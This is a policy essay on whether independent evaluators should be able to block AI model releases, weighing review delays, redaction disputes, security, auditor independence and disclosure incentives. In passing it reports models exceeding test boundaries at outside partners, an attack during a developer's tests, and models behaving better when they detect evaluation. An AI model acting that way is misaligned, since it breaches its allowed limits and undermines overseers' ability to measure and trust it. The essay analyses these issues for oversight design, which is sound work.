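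A release has no control group, because nobody can compare a world in which the developer released the model with one in which it waited. Researchers can still run controlled trials on narrow questions, such as whether novices plan laboratory work better with a model than with a search engine. The worst harms are also rare. Applying a stopping boundary, the preset threshold for ending a clinical trial early, requires counting events, and someone reviewing an AI release may have none to count until the first catastrophe.

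A flecainide tablet is the same in every pharmacy, whereas an AI model's abilities depend on the prompts and tools people use with it, and developers update models after release. *Certified Safe* treats these changes as a reason to give a regulator approval power. But if the regulator had to approve every update, the developer would incur R many times a year for one product.

Drug companies also generally cannot treat patients outside a trial before approval. But AI developers can use a new model internally long before they release it to customers, so a veto over external release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. To catch such dangers, a reviewer needs to see the model before internal deployment, which is closer to the role of a monitoring board than to the FDA's role in approving a drug.

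The procedures apply to AI better than the statistics do. Before testing starts, a developer and a reviewer could sign a charter that fixes which results would put a model over a threshold and how hard the testers must try to bring out its abilities. In the invented case, the two sides would then have argued about prompts and tools months earlier, before either knew whom the answer would favour. The nutrition trial's rule on rejected advice would also work, with a regulator in place of the ethics committee, and would burden the developer very little.

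### Review times and release intervals

Critics of outside approval object that a careful review would take longer than developers take to produce a newer model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had Claude Fable 5 in public use by mid-June, about four months later. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in June and Astra in September, about three months later. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application, and on an urgent one within six. If an AI review took ten months, a developer could have two or three newer models ready before it was allowed to sell the first.

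Outside reviews of AI companies have so far been faster, but still slow by this standard. METR's November report on Anthropic took about 11 weeks, though a reviewer settling a single disputed threshold could probably finish sooner. Hassabis's proposal and Trump's June order both set a limit of a month, which is a quarter to a third of the time between major releases.

This comparison may overstate the effect of the delay. If every model waits a month for review while the developer trains the next one, each model arrives a month late, but the time between models stays the same. The delays would accumulate if the reviewer also had to approve training runs or internal use, because the developer could not start the next stage until each review ended. A month of review at each of three stages could lengthen a four-month cycle to seven months.

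Delay also harms most AI users less than it harms a patient with an untreatable disease. Somebody who waits a month for a new model can still use the old one or a competitor's. But a model that is good at finding security flaws helps defenders repair them, so a month's delay could do real damage if attackers will soon have an equally good one. Suspending a model already in use also does more harm, because customers depend on it, as they did on the two Claude models that the government forced offline in June. For a first release, though, much of the loss is the developer's revenue, some of which goes to rivals.

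The speed objection is strongest when a reviewer starts from nothing a few days before the release. Even the two weeks in the invented case would be tight. An embedded evaluator could begin during training, test early versions, and finish most of her work before the developer wanted to release. Her early findings might not hold for the finished model, but she would know where to look.

She could also review most models briefly and keep the long reviews for those that worried her. Suppose a brief review reduces R from 1 to 0.2, and the other numbers stay as in the first example. The cost per release falls from 1.49 to 0.69, and the veto breaks even at a harm of about 58 instead of 124. A brief review will miss more, but even if s falls from 60% to 40%, the break-even harm is only about 86. This works only if she can tell from a brief review which models need a longer one, which requires her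 to know the developer's earlier models and tests well.

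## Whether secrecy and security rule out binding review

A reviewer can know a developer's models well only if the developer shares information that it gives almost nobody else. Opponents of giving outsiders power over safety decisions warn that trade secrets could reach rivals and that model weights or hazardous findings could leak. They also argue that private reviewers may have no right to see classified evidence, and that sharing information among competitors could break antitrust or securities law.

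All four dangers come from access, so they also count against a deep review that ends only in a published report. They are mostly not specific to a veto, because both kinds of reviewer need the same evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The main difference is that a reviewer who only publishes can write that she was unable to assess something, whereas one with a veto must allow or block the release. A reviewer with a veto therefore needs either enough access to decide or a rule that lets her block the release when the developer hasn't given her enough.

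### Trade secrets

In the invented case, the reviewer needs access to the model with its safeguards off, the trial's design and the novices' answers. She doesn't need the weights, the architecture or the training methods, so a rival who read her whole file would learn little about how to build such a model.

Thresholds for automated AI research are much harder to review. To judge how far AI is speeding up a company's research, a reviewer has to know how fast the research is going and why, which is what competitors most want to learn. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from METR's November report, Anthropic supplied figures on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and unreleased models, and on which employees deserved credit for which progress. METR also held about 15 interviews, but their agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant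 data. A reviewer with a veto over this threshold would need at least as much information as METR got.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported the next month, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside one company would carry its secrets to another. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

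Anthropic answered that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of a report. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

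More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The evaluator METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions, as CNA reported.

Under the agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed (Infobae quotes the company's wording). This makes it riskier for Anthropic to remove a passage just because it is embarrassing.

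Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz also reproduces, are tighter in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

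Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, the public will learn only that a conclusion is less certain than it might have been. A reviewer with the power to hold a release could delay it until the company produced the logs.

### What METR's readers lost

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this project, a broader right than it had with the embedded team. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

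McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who replied to the report, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for them: the details were commercially sensitive, and publishing what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted by ETV Bharat. The second reason is serious, because faster progress elsewhere would worsen the danger METR warned about. But both reasons favour removing the same passages, so a reader cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for the public's benefit and how much for its own.

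According to METR's summary of the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* carries in German, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Because readers can't interpret the evidence themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, they have to rely on METR's judgment much more than METR thinks ideal. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

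Earlier reviews lost less information to redaction. METR (2025) considered Anthropic's redactions to its first sabotage report justified on balance. In its study of agents at four companies, METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. Neither review had to cover in detail what makes one company's research faster than another's, which is probably much of the reason they lost less.

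A report can also leave out evidence without visible redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered an Anthropic report that had no specific redactions to assess but relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep these private.

### Leaks of weights and dangerous findings

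The theft of a model's weights is the most serious kind of leak, because the thief could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. But a reviewer can question a model without holding its weights, just as a customer does. She does need a version with the safeguards off, and if she tests whether it can help someone build a weapon, her records may contain the instructions. Publishing a review adds another risk, because even a careful report has to reveal something about what the model could do, while a refusal to approve the model can be much less specific.

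Outside testers have had security problems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and that others later probed its public systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the attackers used the key for three weeks. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, and the key worked only for public models. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more dangerous.

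A model under review can also cause a security breach itself. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. This also happens in developers' own tests, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so excluding outsiders would not remove the risk. The risk is a good reason to have reviewers test the model on the developer's premises instead of sending it to them.

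The security risk of outside review depends little on whether the reviewer has a veto, but it does depend on how many developers the reviewer covers. If one body had to approve every major release in the country, its files would cover every leading developer and would attract the world's best-equipped spies. If several bodies shared the work, each would hold less information, although some might guard it badly.

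### Classified information

For most dangers, the evidence about a model isn't classified, but the knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous answer may be. A reviewer testing whether a model helps with nuclear weapons could collect its answers and not know which were correct, because the government keeps that information secret.

Classification does not by itself exclude private reviewers. Thousands of American companies already handle classified material under government supervision, with vetted staff and approved premises. But clearing a reviewer can take many months and usually requires American citizenship, which would exclude many of the best-qualified people. A government laboratory could instead grade a model's answers and share only the result. In 2025, for example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs of dangerous conversations, written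 at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company's staff.

A veto lets a reviewer act on a result she is not allowed to explain, which she could do little with if she could only publish. But if she has no clearance, she has to rely on the laboratory's account of the result. Secrecy is therefore a reason to have the government decide such cases rather than a private body alone, at least for nuclear dangers.

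### Antitrust and securities law

Competitors who exchange sensitive plans can break antitrust law even if they never agree on a price. An outside reviewer can avoid most of this risk by receiving each company's evidence separately and passing none of it on. Companies planning a merger do something similar when they let a "clean team" of outside advisers see both sides' figures. The nuclear industry's practice of sending engineers from one company to inspect another would be much riskier among AI developers.

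Secrecy becomes a problem again if the reviewer wants to know a rival's plans, because a hold prevents less harm when an equally capable model is about to appear anyway. But if she approves a release for that reason, the developer can guess that a rival's model is coming. The safest rule is to consider only models already on the market. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, using only public ones. They avoided exchanging unreleased models, but the tests came too late to affect a first release.

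A veto adds an antitrust problem that a published review mostly lacks. If a developer's rivals have a say in the body that refuses a release, the refusal can look like a group of companies shutting out a competitor, even if nobody exchanged secrets.

American securities law allows a listed company to share important news with outside reviewers who have agreed to keep it confidential, though it forbids giving such news selectively to investors and analysts. Reviewers and their colleagues must not trade on what they learn. In its confidentiality policy, METR (2026) also warns its staff about forecasting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. A veto makes secrecy harder to maintain, because a listed company that could not sell its main new model would have to avoid misleading investors about it.

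### Protections and what they cost

When reviewers work on site, as METR's embedded staff do at Anthropic, more material stays in the building. But the company controls their working conditions and could cut off their access within minutes. The measures Reuters described also included having employees watch evaluators at work, which would make it harder for other staff to speak freely.

Reviewers can also reduce the risk of leaks by handling information carefully. At METR, new employees go through background and reference checks and practise answering awkward questions. Unreleased models have animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. But restricting access leaves fewer colleagues able to catch a mistake. METR also tells its staff not to comment on developers using non-public information, so the best-informed outsiders often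 have to stay out of public arguments.

Another measure under discussion would bar reviewers from working for two rival developers at once. This would reduce the risk that a reviewer carries ideas from one to the other, and it might persuade Anthropic to share details of its architecture. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR could no longer work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few others could replace it. A ban that applied only to individuals would be less disruptive, but METR would need more staff.

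Reviewers can write a full report for a few readers and a shorter one for the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full November report, by subpoena if necessary. Each additional reader of a full report could leak it, and the public still has to trust those who have read it.

Technical methods could reduce the need for trust. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, partly to keep their test questions secret. The paper explores cryptographic and hardware-based methods that would let a test run without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

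The hardware approach puts the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner out. But in October 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secrets from such enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a developer running the test in its own data centre would have.

A developer can use cryptography to prove, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer, but the proofs are slow to compute. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 10,000 one-pass answers would take a single machine about 104 days, and a model that reasons at length makes thousands of passes per answer. Faster methods have followed, but these proofs still suit short, fixed tests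 better than an investigation in which the reviewer doesn't yet know what to look for.

### Whether secrecy favours a veto

If a developer removes the evidence from a published review, customers and legislators have less reason to believe the reviewer, so the developer partly controls how much pressure the review can put on it. A reviewer with a veto can block a decision without having to persuade customers or legislators.

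In the earlier numerical example, where a wrong release does 1,000 units of harm, a veto adds 1.2 units of benefit per release if the developer heeds nine in ten published objections. If redactions weaken the reports so much that the developer heeds only half of the objections, the veto adds 6 units and loses about 0.25 to mistaken holds that the developer would have overridden.

METR's November report suggests that redaction makes publication less useful, but not useless. The report's conclusions made news worldwide, and McCandlish responded the same day. But METR's finding matched what Anthropic had already been saying about its own progress, and a redacted report that contradicted the developer would have been easier to dismiss.

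The best reply is that nobody can check a secret veto either. A reviewer might block a safe model because she misread a test, or approve a dangerous one to stay on good terms with the company. Since outsiders could not detect either mistake, she would probably make more of them over time. If a wrong release does only 50 units of harm and the developer heeds half the objections, the veto is only slightly better, at 0.3 against 0.25. If her rate of mistaken holds then doubles, the veto does more harm than good. Secrecy therefore strengthens the case for a veto mainly where the possible harm is very large.

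Keeping a refusal secret also lets the company choose which of the reasons to disclose. For many years the FDA generally kept its letters refusing new drugs confidential. In a 2015 study in the *BMJ*, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and the press releases repeated only 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients taking the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. The FDA began publishing such letters in bulk in 2025, with trade secrets removed.

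An outside reviewer could likewise publish each refusal and its general grounds, and give the full evidence to a judge or another body with the same access. American courts already require something like this in national security cases. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company ordered to give up its wind-farm projects near a Navy site had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but no right to the classified evidence. An AI developer would usually be in a better position, because most of the evidence against its model would come from the developer itself.

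## Whether outsiders can be competent and stay independent

A reviewer who sees all of a developer's evidence still needs the expertise to understand it and the willingness to say things the developer won't like. Both are in doubt, because many of the people who know most about these models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them.

### Staff, money and time

METR, probably the best-known independent evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months (CNBC, 2026), compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. Apollo is also small, so lending OpenAI six people for four months is a large commitment. CAISI's budget is $15 million, about a fifth of what METR's donors promised.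 UK AISI is better off, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

Governments have the most trouble competing on pay. UK AISI advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, and the ordinary American federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Some people will accept much lower pay for work they think matters, but an agency can't count on finding hundreds of them.

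Outside evaluators are short of time, and more money would not fix that. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

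Access can also give a small team more material than it can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about auditing an entire company, but reviewing a single disputed threshold is a much smaller job. In the invented case, a biologist and an engineer who is good at prompting might manage it in a few weeks.

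An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that METR, Apollo, SecureBio and the big security and audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation is still missing. That seems right for a handful of major releases a year, but it is less convincing for a body that would also have to approve training runs and internal use at every large developer.

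### What nobody can measure well

Some of the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities affects developers and outsiders alike. METR tracks progress partly by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, the newest models already failed relatively few of them. In November it said that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Harder tasks are expensive to prepare because someone has to find out how long a person needs for them, which can take weeks for a single task.

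Research on how much AI speeds up programmers has a different problem. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that timing a programmer on each task works poorly when she has several AI agents working on different tasks at once. In cybersecurity, many models now score so highly on routine tests that the scores no longer distinguish them. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, calls this "a crisis in benchmarking" in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and suspects that companies may be training on the tests. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do.

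These problems affect developers as much as outsiders, so they aren't a reason to leave the decision with the developer. But they weaken the claim that a second decision-maker would decide better. They also make independence more important, because when the evidence supports several readings, a reviewer who wants to please the developer can more easily do so without anyone noticing.

### Matching the developer or checking its argument

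Reviewers can spot some flaws in safety evidence without knowing how to train a model. For example, one of METR's objections to Anthropic's argument about automated research was that a survey was too small. In July 2025, UK AISI criticised many of the tests for scheming (a model secretly working against the people who run it) on grounds that a good experimental psychologist could also have raised. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI found that many relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. AISI compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers excited by the idea of talking to apes read too much into chimpanzees' signing.

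But checking an argument won't reveal a danger that the tests missed. In the invented case, the reviewer had to be better than the developer at getting strong answers out of the model and know enough biology to grade them, but she didn't need the developer's other skills.

How much skill a reviewer needs also depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, she can refuse approval because its argument is flawed, but if she must show that the model is dangerous, she has to build a better test herself. Putting the burden on the developer therefore makes a less expert reviewer useful. It also leads to more mistaken holds, because a model can be below the threshold even when the developer's argument is flawed.

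### Accenture's two jobs

Capture happens when reviewers come to serve the interests of those they review. They may do so for money, a future job or continued access, or because they share the developer's outlook. Money is the most familiar cause, and Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator immediately raised that issue.

Anthropic gave the embedded evaluation work to Accenture, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, in the lead, as it announced on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is also a major business partner of Anthropic. The two companies set up a joint business group in December 2025, and Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants to bring Claude to its clients, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner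 scale* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, Hinton among them, published a letter on what it takes for an embedded evaluator to be independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions:

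- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

On any ordinary reading, Accenture fails the letter's condition about other business. Anthropic's direct funding of the work doesn't by itself violate any of the letter's conditions, which rule out payment only if it depends on the result.

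Anthropic argues that the work is too urgent to wait for a settled system of funding, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. This addresses the funding, but Accenture's consulting business is a greater threat to its independence. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would add about $200 million a year to the roughly $70 billion Accenture reports in annual revenue. Accenture's consultants are trying to persuade companies to rely on Claude, and a published finding that a Claude model is dangerous would make that harder, whoever paid for the finding.

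A strict separation between the evaluators and the consultants would help, but the head of Faculty, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Anthropic's standards don't clearly resolve it either. Under its June framework, an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and the *individuals* doing the review should have no major conflicts, which Faculty's staff might satisfy. Clubic reported that by October Anthropic wanted evaluators with no financial or operational dependence on it, a standard that is harder for Accenture to meet.

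*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites a precedent from accounting. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen failed to stop one of the largest frauds in American history and did not survive the scandal.

### Access, jobs and a shared outlook

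METR avoids most financial conflicts of interest with AI companies. It takes no payment from them and, according to METR, can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use free tokens (computing that developers would otherwise charge for). In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR admitted that the free tokens and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

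A reviewer who takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. If a developer stops cooperating with METR, METR loses the access that makes its reports worth reading. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. This arrangement may have done METR no harm, but a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to accept edits she would otherwise refuse.

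Career ties also threaten assessors' independence, but more slowly. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who later join companies they assessed, and about those who come from a developer and still hold shares they can't yet sell. A young evaluator who could one day earn several times her current salary at Anthropic may not want its staff to remember her as unfair.

A shared outlook is the hardest threat to independence to detect, because it can arise without anyone acting improperly. Evaluators and developers' safety staff read the same papers, go to the same conferences and often used to be colleagues. They may sincerely agree about which dangers matter and how much risk is tolerable, and both be wrong. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies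 or their executives, which is a good answer to concerns about fees but only partly addresses its ties. The Straits Times reported no evidence from Sacks that the ties had changed a finding, and METR's harsh review in May counts against his criticism.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

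Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

1. The factory no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
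2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones made most of the reduction.

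Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported much more honestly under the new rules but still distorted their readings under the old ones, so they evidently knew how to measure and the old incentives were the problem.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The auditors also had no power to close a factory, but the regulator did, so factories had reason to clean up once the regulator was getting accurate reports. The result is encouraging for people who want honest outside review backed by government power, but it provides little evidence about what honest reports would achieve alone.

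A back-check also needs a right answer to compare with. Two competent teams should get similar numbers from the same chimney but may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Models are easier to recheck later, though, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas emissions change from week to week. A second team could rerun a sample of the reviewer's tests months afterward. Anthropic's framework includes random assignment and pooled funding but no back-checks, though they would probably transfer to AI better than anything else in the Gujarat package.

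### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities the banks were selling. A bank could show a new security to several agencies, compare their preliminary opinions and hire the most generous. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It found that 83% of those given the top grade in 2006 eventually lost it.

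Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as competition from a third credit rating agency, Fitch, increased in the corporate bond market, ratings from the two established agencies became more generous and predicted defaults less well. The same could happen with AI safety reviews if developers choose among competing verifiers.

The way the rating agencies were paid was only part of the problem. Their models relied on data from years of rising house prices and badly underestimated the chance that prices would fall across the whole country at once. Many bankers and investors made the same mistake with their own money, so an agency with no conflict of interest in its funding could have made it too.

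### What each remedy would fix

*Pooled funding* keeps a reviewer's income from depending on any one developer's goodwill. It works only if developers can't withdraw their contributions after a bad report, so a law probably has to set the fee. It doesn't address Accenture's consulting business or a reviewer's need for access.

*Random assignment*, as in Anthropic's June framework, is the strongest answer to what the company calls "evaluator shopping". It also makes reviewers less dependent on developers for access, because a developer couldn't exclude a reviewer for having been harsh last time. But Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do the same job. If only one or two organisations can test a model's biological abilities well, random assignment changes little. Frequent reassignment would also lose the knowledge that an embedded evaluator builds up over months, so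 each assignment should probably last a couple of years.

Random assignment can also be hard to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan under which a board would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

*Cooling-off periods* make evaluators wait before taking jobs with developers. The evidence on how much they are needed is mixed. Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that Moody's analysts who later moved to investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues, apparently because good work got them hired. The exception was when they rated securities that their future employers had underwritten. This favours a narrow ban on joining a company one has recently reviewed over a general ban on joining the industry. But when there are only a few large developers, even a narrow ban rules out much of the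 job market, so talented people may refuse to become evaluators unless somebody pays them during the wait.

Rating evaluators gives them a reputation to protect. Anthropic suggests criteria such as the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning. This would reward good writing as well as careful work, and it would be hard to apply when redactions have removed the evidence. Ratings based on back-checks would be harder to game. Neither kind of rating helps much if the raters share the evaluators' assumptions.

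*Government evaluators* don't need a developer's fees, and a statute can give them a legal right to access. Better-paid jobs can still tempt them, more than they tempt METR's staff if government salaries are lower. They also depend on the politicians who control their budget.

None of these remedies does much about a shared outlook. The only plausible way to address it is to include reviewers with different backgrounds, such as hospital infection specialists or people who investigate air crashes. Accenture also sells Claude, which makes it a worse reviewer, but it might still be useful because it knows how ordinary companies use AI and is less likely than METR to share the safety researchers' assumptions.

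### Reviewers who come from the laboratories

Many of the best-qualified outsiders used to work at AI developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Miles Brundage, who led the writing of the proposal for a profession of auditors, was OpenAI's policy chief before he started an institute to promote independent audits (Fortune, 2026).

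Former employees of AI developers know which internal documents to ask for and which reassuring results to distrust. Some left because they disagreed with their employer, which may make them tougher reviewers than anyone else, or may make the developer think they have a grudge. Without them, an outside body would be much less able to repeat a difficult test, but if it relied on them alone, its reviewers would share the industry's habits of thought.

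A reasonable rule would let former employees review their old company only after they have sold their shares and a year or two has passed, and let them review its competitors sooner. They could run the tests, where experience counts most, while colleagues from outside the field help judge whether the developer's argument holds. Selling the shares may be the hardest condition to meet, because employees of a private company often can't sell when they like. A new evaluator might have to give up a large sum or wait for her old employer to go public.

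## How a veto changes what developers test, write down and say

Even a skilled and independent reviewer depends on the developer's staff to run tests, keep records and speak frankly. If she can block a release, any of these can cost the developer money. An engineer who writes "I think this model is over the threshold" gives her a reason to refuse, which the engineer could have avoided by not running the test. Opponents of a veto therefore worry that developers would learn less about their own models and write down less of what they learn.

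### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples who may stay silent about how many are inside but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller gives no number, they assume the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise found that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Sellers therefore disclose what they know unless it is the worst possible news, in which case they gain nothing by speaking.

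Voluntary disclosure works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. Dranove and Jin reviewed the evidence in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) and found that sellers often do not disclose everything voluntarily. According to Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), one reason is that a silent firm may not have tested its product.

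Forcing firms to disclose their results can make this worse. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Matthews and Postlewaite showed that a seller will decline to test only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller gains nothing by not testing. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers infer that a silent, law-abiding seller has not tested, and they treat its product as average.

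Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers spend too much on finding things out when disclosure is voluntary, and that a duty to disclose is better. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, showed that mandatory disclosure isn't the best rule when the seller knows more than the buyer before investigating, as an AI developer usually would. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better.

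In all this work the audience is a buyer, who can pay less or refuse to buy. A reviewer with a veto can stop the sale, so a bad result harms the developer more. Buyers' suspicion also pressures a developer less when the danger is to people other than the buyer, because a customer may not care whether anyone tested if the model could help with biological weapons.

### What a veto does to one test

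Suppose a test costs a developer 1 unit and is worth 2, because it shows the staff how to improve the model. The test has a 10% chance of a result that would lead the reviewer to hold the release, and a hold costs the developer 30. Without a veto, the developer gains 2 − 1 = 1 by running the test. With a veto, it can expect to lose 2, since 2 − 1 − (0.1 × 30) = −2. Unless the test is compulsory, the developer skips it, and one time in ten it releases a model with a danger nobody noticed.

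A reviewer who can only publish warnings discourages testing less than one with a veto. If a published warning costs the developer 5 in lost sales, the test is still worth 0.5 to the developer.

### Ways of knowing and recording less

No AI developer yet needs an outsider's approval to release a model, so any account of how developers would respond to a veto is a prediction. Companies in other industries have done most of what critics fear, though usually for several reasons at once.

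A developer's simplest response to a veto is to run fewer optional tests. For decades, American law required chemical companies to report evidence that a chemical posed a serious risk, but did not generally require them to test a new chemical before making it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported that only about 15% of companies' notices about new chemicals included health or safety tests. Testing is also expensive, so the duty to report bad news may explain little of why so few notices included tests.

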